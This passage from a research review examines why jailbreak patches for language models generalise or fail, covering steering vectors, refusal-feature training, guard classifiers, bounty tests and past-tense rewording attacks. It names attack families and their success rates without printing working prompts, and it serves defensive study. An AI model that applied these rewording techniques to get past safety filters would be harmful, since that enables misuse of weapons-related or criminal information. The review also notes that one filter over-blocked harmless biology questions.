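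But when Park and colleagues tested the model repaired against the past-tense attack on the other two attacks, GCG succeeded 1% of the time and LogiBreak 15%. The past-tense repair worked almost as well as the repairs made for those attacks, even though the lists of heads had little or nothing in common.

Perhaps the three attacks share a cause that the search for heads missed. A simpler explanation is that the repair made the model refuse more requests in general, as the OR-Bench-Hard results suggest. Testing the model repaired with random heads against GCG and LogiBreak would help decide between these explanations. If that model resisted them equally well, the transfer would have little to do with which heads were chosen.

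### Steering one attack with the vector of another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. They began by testing 25 types of jailbreak on four open chat models, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they compared the model's activations at the last token of the instruction for the same requests with and without the jailbreak. The average difference is a "jailbreak vector", the direction in which that type moves the activations.

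They then steered the model by subtracting a vector while it answered jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. Each vector stopped most jailbreaks of other types as well as its own. With any of the vectors, at most 14% of these jailbreaks still worked on average, and in many cases none did. With a random vector of the same size, between 57% and 71% still worked, and some of those that failed produced garbled answers instead of refusals.

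The vectors also worked in reverse. When Ball and colleagues added them to plain harmful requests on Vicuna 13B, the model gave harmful answers between 34% and 83% of the time, depending on the vector. With a random vector, the rate was 3%.

Their PCA maps are another example of how two-dimensional pictures can mislead. The vectors worked across clusters, even though the separate clusters for different types of jailbreak could easily suggest separate mechanisms. The maps also didn't show that the vectors had partly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

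Ball and colleagues investigated whether different jailbreaks all work by making the model represent requests as less harmful. They compared activations for harmful questions and harmless rewrites to find a direction for harmfulness, and most successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' similarity to it. But jailbreaks that reduced the similarity more were not consistently more successful. One role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B while reducing the similarity relatively little. The study left out jailbreaks that use base64 and rot13, two common text encodings, and those that need several turns of conversation, so the results may not apply to every family of jailbreaks.

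### A single refusal feature

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that suppressing a single "refusal feature" is a general mechanism of jailbreaks. This feature is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and for harmless instructions. In three open models, four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks) all moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to the feature. When the researchers restored the feature to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks almost completely stopped working.

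They used the idea in a training method called ReFAT. It fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and removes the refusal feature from the activations some of the time, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The comparison models received ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before training, after ordinary refusal training and after ReFAT. The last row gives the results for an attack that removes the feature directly.

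| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1 → 28.3 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 57.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 54.7 → 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 → 29.1 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 43.4 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 29.5 → 8.75 |
| AutoDAN | 2.07 → 1.45 → 0.85 | 77.4 → 50.1 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 11.8 → 6.54 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.13 → 7.22 → 5.54 | 72.9 → 15.3 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.90 → 9.90 |
| Feature removed | 53.3 → 50.8 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 70.0 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 44.2 → 18.8 |

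Models trained on the same requests and refusals resisted GCG and PAIR much better with ReFAT than with ordinary refusal training. ReFAT didn't make them refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions, though the training data included other questions from XSTest. This is good evidence that the attacks share something that training can exploit.

It is weaker evidence that one feature explains all jailbreaks. When GCG still broke the ReFAT version of Llama, the prompt had often led the model to answer in another language, such as Italian, or in very colloquial English. The feature misses these cases, so it can hardly be universal. Yu and colleagues had calculated it from a narrower range of instructions, and suggest using more varied ones in future.

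Restoring the feature might also stop an attack that works in some other way, because a strong enough push towards refusal may block an attack regardless of its mechanism. Ball and colleagues found that adding a similar harmfulness direction could make a model refuse even harmless questions.

Different attacks could also affect the same final refusal step by different routes. Steering might then restore refusal against many attacks by acting on that step directly, while a patch for one attack leaves the others working. Park and colleagues describe one such route for the past-tense attack. They think some attention heads detect the tense early on and prevent a later refusal step from starting, even though the model has recognised the harm.

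### Probes that fail on new attacks

If all successful jailbreaks produced similar activations inside a model, a detector trained on some of them should recognise others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. They trained probes, small classifiers, to predict whether an attack would succeed from the activations at the end of the prompt.

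The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two when tested on attack types included in their training. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and held each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was mostly under 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. This can happen if a feature associated with success in the training attacks is associated with failure in the held-out attack.

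Pushing the model's activations in the direction a probe associated with jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers to plain requests, so the probe had detected something that affects behaviour. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

The one exception was the Mistral model, on which the probes transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues point out that this model had no safety fine-tuning, but there were also far more successful attacks on it to train the probes on. The median attack worked on 26% of requests to Mistral and 2% of requests to Llama-3.2-3B, where the best attack worked on 14%, or about 42 of 300 requests. Some of the poor transfer may therefore come from a shortage of successful attacks in the training data.

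These results are more compatible with those of Ball and colleagues than they seem. A probe has to find what distinguishes a successful attack from a failed one, which may vary between attacks, while steering only has to push the model back towards refusal. Even so, steering may not transfer as widely as Ball and colleagues' tests suggest. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that existing steering defences fail on unseen attacks because they depend on a fixed set of training examples.

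### Counting the combinations

A different explanation for narrow patches needs no access to the model. Attackers can apply one rewording after another, for example by putting a request in the past tense, translating it and placing it in a story. With 20 rewordings, used up to three at a time without repeats, and counting different orders separately, the number of combinations is

$$20+(20\times19)+(20\times19\times18)=20+380+6{,}840=7{,}240.$$

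The number of combinations grows quickly as people discover new rewordings. A 21st rewording would add 1,181, because it can appear alone or with one or two of the others, in any order.

The number of possible combinations overstates the danger, since many are useless or nearly identical. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 rewordings and found that only a small fraction worked better than a single rewording.

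More fundamentally, a model does not need to see every combination if it can generalise over them. The WildJailbreak experiment supports this. Its 5,688 tactics can form about 16 million pairs, but after training that included 50,000 attack-shaped harmful prompts, new prompts from the same collection succeeded only 1.7% of the time. The model must have learned something that applied to combinations it had never seen. Similarly, Fu and colleagues' theorem on short suffixes shows that, in a very simple model, training on short attacks can limit the damage from longer ones.

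In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) develop this reply into a training method. They break known jailbreaks down into basic skills and find that a few skills from earlier attacks are usually enough to describe a new one, especially as the collection of skills grows. They then train a model on varied combinations of skills instead of on separate attacks. They report much better resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, with little over-refusal. They also found that the range of skills covered mattered, not just the amount of data.

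This kind of generalisation still has to be very reliable. Suppose a patched model recognises each rewording 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would recognise all three rewordings in a chain about 86% of the time, and an attacker who tried ten different chains would have a 79% chance of getting past the model at least once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* finds, in a theoretical model, that an attacker who can combine skills to hide a harmful purpose has an inherent advantage over the defender.

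Developers also can't assume that this generalisation will happen. Kim and colleagues' patch for unfinished sentences mostly failed to carry over to other openings, even though the openings were much more alike than a cipher and a short story are. A model that handles every combination of 20 known rewordings may still have no defence against a 21st. In 2024, the past tense was one such rewording for most of the models Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested.

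## Patching after release: updated filters and the record of deployed models

A developer who cannot predict the next rewording can still respond quickly once somebody finds it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should mainly watch for new attacks and block each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a model that resists everything. They point out that people have publicly broken even the best defences, including representation rerouting, within hours of release.

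The natural place for such a patch is a guard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a large chatbot is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. A developer can retrain a small classifier every week without making the chatbot worse at maths or conversation. But classifiers have gaps too, and harmful requests written in the past tense got past the filter in front of OpenAI's o1 models.

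### One observed example of each attack

Peng and colleagues tested rapid response on six attack strategies. They also prepared an altered version of each strategy to imitate an attacker who adjusts an old attack after a patch.

| Strategy | General idea | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps revising the request | Adds translated words, misspellings and stray characters |
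| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a harmless-looking task | Uses another kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for warnings in place of refusals | Adds further pressure to comply |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | The prompt contains many invented harmful answers | Contains more of them |
| Crescendo | The conversation approaches the request gradually | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | Uses a different code |

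The same guard, Meta's Llama Guard 2, screened prompts for the chatbots GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers gave the defender one or a few successful examples of each attack strategy. Another language model then wrote roughly 1,000 variants per strategy, each copying the approach of an observed example but asking for something else harmful. The test attacks used harmful requests that did not appear in the observed examples.

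They compared five defences, all of which used the look-alikes:

- fine-tuning the guard on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts
- showing the guard the five most similar known attacks whenever it judges a prompt
- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the prompts
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks
- having a language model write safety reminders for the system to add to prompts.

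Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on the altered versions. Text patterns also cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the same kinds of attack but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions, as expected from a method that matches wording.

"One example" understates how much data the patch used, since the guard trained on 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts, nearly all of them look-alikes. When the researchers replaced the look-alikes with repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of look-alikes. Both training sets were the same size, so this is a cleaner test of variety than most of the experiments on fine-tuning chatbots,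 which changed variety and quantity together.

The 93.6% measures protection against altered versions of strategies the guard had already seen, not against new strategies. The cipher examples in training, for instance, used two codes, and the altered version used a third. The guard also trained on all six strategies at once, so it had already seen some of the alterations in other strategies. Translated words, misspellings and stray characters were new to PAIR, but they were among the changes that ReNeLLM makes. The benchmark has no strategy that the defender never sees, though it would have been easy to train on five and test on the sixth.

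Peng and colleagues also seem to have generated the test attacks before updating the guard, so PAIR and Crescendo, which normally adjust to refusals, could not adjust to the patch. This matters because the CHASE model resisted every prompt in a stored PAIR set but still answered most requests when PAIR ran against it directly.

### Holding false alarms steady

A guard gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold. Fine-tuning on thousands of attacks could make it block more prompts of every kind, which would reduce successful attacks without making the guard better at recognising attacks. Peng and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after fine-tuning, so that the system refused the same share of prompts in the training data as before. They then measured refusals on harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found only a minimal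 increase.

This is an advantage of patching a filter. A developer who fine-tunes the chatbot itself has no equally simple setting to adjust, and has to change the training data and fine-tune again if over-refusal rises too far.

The method probably works somewhat less well than the result suggests. The guard's new training data included WildChat prompts, which it had probably never trained on before, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit may come from this. Automated tools had also removed inappropriate content from the WildChat prompts, so the test is a weak check on harmless prompts that look like attacks, the kind that patched chatbots refused most often.

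### Why a rough patch can beat a thorough one

Rapid response depends on someone noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful answers after the system has sent them, perhaps with checks too slow or expensive to run beforehand. Bug bounties can help, especially if honest researchers tend to find the same attacks as malicious users, who have good reason to keep theirs private.

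The patch also has to arrive in time. Suppose an attack obtains $u$ harmful answers a day and would stay in use for $D$ days, and a patch on day $T$ cuts its success by a share $r$. The total number of harmful answers is

$$uT+(1-r)\,u\,(D-T).$$

Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers a day without a patch. Over a year, a patch that cuts that number by 93.6% after one week leaves about 3,000 harmful answers, while one that cuts it by 99.6% after 30 days leaves about 3,100. Most of the harmful answers under the slower patch come before it is deployed, so the extra three weeks of work don't reduce the total.

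Peng and colleagues accept that this reasoning fails if one answer can do great damage. The approach is suited to countering misuse that takes many exchanges, or attackers who try a new jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something dangerous. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the response system works may design attacks to evade it.

### Whether filters keep up with later attacks

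Piet and colleagues tested filters against attacks in the order they appeared. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Over the whole test period, the fixed filter missed about 4% of jailbreaks, while the one retrained every week missed 0.3%. The retraining used no new human labels. Each week the filter labelled the latest prompts itself and trained on those labels, and it performed as well as a filter retrained on correct labels.

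This worked because the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for their favourites. Piet and colleagues simulated daily use by drawing popular or rising templates more often and attaching different harmful requests to them. Each template appeared about 40 times on average, which gave the filter many chances to learn it. Real users copy popular jailbreaks, so the simulation is reasonable for them, but the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or try to evade it.

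Self-labelling was also fragile. When the filter started with one week of labelled data and retrained monthly on its own labels, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-alarm rate, barely below the 4.5% for a filter that never retrained. With correct labels, monthly retraining reduced the miss rate to 0.2%.

Piet and colleagues then ran a kind of test that *Rapid Response* lacks, trying the continually updated filter on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that do not appear in their dataset. The filter had missed almost no attacks of familiar kinds, but among the prompts that obtained harmful answers, it caught only 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN.

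A second system is designed to detect such attacks by what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. After the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it on ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones.

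The second system acts only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer, and it wrongly flags about 1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add examples of the new attack to the filter's training data. Used this way, it could provide the early notice that rapid response requires.

### Preparing filters before an attack appears

Anthropic has tried to build filters that cover attacks nobody has reported yet, though only for a few especially dangerous subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models generate examples of both, then vary them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak styles. The team trains one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the chatbot writes them.

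The researchers offered bounties of up to $15,000 to people who could break a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted jailbreak got it to answer all ten in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable as a product.

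An improved version of the classifiers, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only an estimated 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. The classifiers cut the success rate of stored jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. These jailbreaks used rewordings and attack styles that the researchers had left out of the training data, and some were entirely new.

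This is much better evidence of protection against unseen attacks than the altered versions in *Rapid Response*. Adding more kinds of rewording to the training data generally improved the classifiers, which suggests that broad coverage helped. However, all the test attacks sought answers to ten questions on the subject the filter had trained on, and nobody adapted the attacks to the finished system. The improved version raised few false alarms, but it was tested only on stored attacks. Only the prototype had faced determined people, and it withstood them while refusing almost half of ordinary traffic.

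*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a successor filter on both user traffic and attacks by bounty hunters. The filter judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it. In a December 2025 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries, some of which may have been real attacks. Bounty hunters made about 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

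The headline rates make the improvement in protection over the previous generation look more certain than it is. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The size of the improvement in false alarms depends on which earlier figure is the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but they report a 0.073% refusal rate for their own last-generation system.

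Bounty results are also limited evidence of what an attacker could do. Participants found no jailbreak that worked on every question against an intermediate version of the new filter, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest known attack evades deployed classifiers almost completely.

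### A patch to a model already on sale

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a filter update that Anthropic made under government pressure in June 2026. Three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and it trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Access returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

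Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company gives no block rate for variants of it or for other attacks, so the figure shows only that the patch worked against the attack it was made for. Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

The episode is an imperfect example of rapid response because the suspension kept anyone from using the attack while Anthropic worked on the patch. Developers normally have to patch a model while it is in use. Anthropic also maintains that the risk was low, since several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

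False alarms can take longer to fix than the original gap. Fable 5's separate biology filter sent some questions to a less capable model. Two months after the model's release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced how often this happened by about 85% in the company's tests. The filter had evidently been diverting many harmless questions, including ones about symptoms and lab results.

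Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks to hear about attacks sooner, and has published a draft scale for rating their severity. The draft criteria include how many different harmful tasks a jailbreak makes possible and how easily other people could find it. The scale could help a developer decide which attacks need a rough fix within hours and which can wait for a better one.

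### Old attacks fail while new ones work

Developers seldom describe their patches this openly, so outsiders often try to infer them by comparing successive models. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that stored GCG strings and past-tense questions each succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the same judge. With the newer GPT-4o, the rate fell to 1% for the strings but rose to 65% for the past-tense questions. The researchers see this as developers patching known attacks while their models remain vulnerable to new ones.

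OpenAI may have added GCG examples to its training data, but the fall from 47% to 1% could have other causes. Vicuna, the model used to find the strings, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so the strings may have worked unusually well on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently, which could break strings that the search had tuned token by token. Better general refusal training, an unannounced filter or a greater ability to ignore meaningless text could have had the same effect.

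The rise in past-tense success is equally ambiguous. GPT-4o may have been more willing to answer, or it may have given more detailed answers, which a judge is more likely to count as harmful.

Outsiders can narrow down the possibilities by running a new search for strings, or by adding similar strings to harmless questions and checking whether the model refuses. Wei and colleagues used a harmless control of this kind to infer that Anthropic had trained Claude against role play. But only the developer's records could show whether refusals of harmless questions came from a few hundred training examples, a new training objective or a separate filter.

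The same difficulty arises with GPT-5. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested harmful requests reworded as multiple-choice questions. Across seven conditions on one set of prompts, the success rate ranged from 13% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 12% for GPT-5. Training on harmful multiple-choice questions could explain the lower rates, but OpenAI had also changed its approach to safety training. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, the company had moved from training refusals to "safe-completion", which aims for answers that are as helpful as safety allows.

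SC Media also reports that GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on an academic benchmark of jailbreaks. But several groups of researchers reported new jailbreaks of GPT-5 soon after its release. A model's resistance to published attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

### The past tense after 2024

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested whether a prompt's tense still affected how newer models responded. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful prompts based on risks in Nigeria, including fraud, exam cheating, election interference and locally made firearms. They put each prompt into several tenses in English and Hausa, a West African language, and sent every version once to each of three models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

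| Model | English, present | English, past | English, future | Hausa, present | Hausa, past | Hausa, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 83 | 37 | 70 | 85 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 92 | 58 | 67 | 83 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 85 | 43 | 52 | 78 | 23 |

On average, past-tense prompts succeeded 84.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the present tense and 42.8% for the future. The 84.4% is not directly comparable to GPT-4o's 88% in the 2024 experiment, so the similar figures don't show that little had changed. The models answered most of these prompts even in the present tense, whereas GPT-4o had answered only 1% of JailbreakBench's direct requests. Many of the Nigerian prompts are milder, and a question about how students used to cheat may deserve an answer. The automated judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with human experts on 87% of a sample of answers,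 but that does not mean the prompts are equally dangerous.

The differences between tenses are more informative. The 2024 experiment could not fully separate the effect of the past tense from those of the question form and repeated attempts. Said and Sani's present-tense prompts already used the "how to" form, and each version had a single attempt. The past tense still raised the success rate for every model in both languages, so the tense itself, or the mention of an earlier time, seems to matter. The future tense lowered the rate, except for GPT-5.1 in English, where it made almost no difference.

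The language results may reflect patching. Earlier work found that attacks translated into languages with little online text succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. In the new tests, Gemini and Claude were slightly safer in Hausa than in English overall, although GPT-5.1 was still much less safe in Hausa when the prompts were in the present tense. Said and Sani suggest that developers trained the models on the earlier attacks. Better general knowledge of Hausa could also explain the change, and Said and Sani had no access to the training data that would distinguish the two explanations.

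Rewording requests in the past tense also works on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (2026) found that this rewording alone produced harmful images for 41% of prompts with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 57% with Google's Nano Banana Pro when the attacker had up to eight attempts. The future tense reached 20% and 30%. Image generators differ too much from chatbots to compare the rates directly, but the past tense again worked better than the future tense.

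Said and Sani's tests came about 17 months after Andriushchenko and Flammarion published the attack and a fine-tuning experiment that nearly stopped it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developers may never have added past-tense examples, or may have added them only for subjects more dangerous than exam cheating and fraud. They may also have worried that the models would refuse too many ordinary questions about history. Repeating the original JailbreakBench test on the newer models, along with harmless questions about the past, would show whether the gap had closed for more serious requests and how often the models refused the harmless questions.
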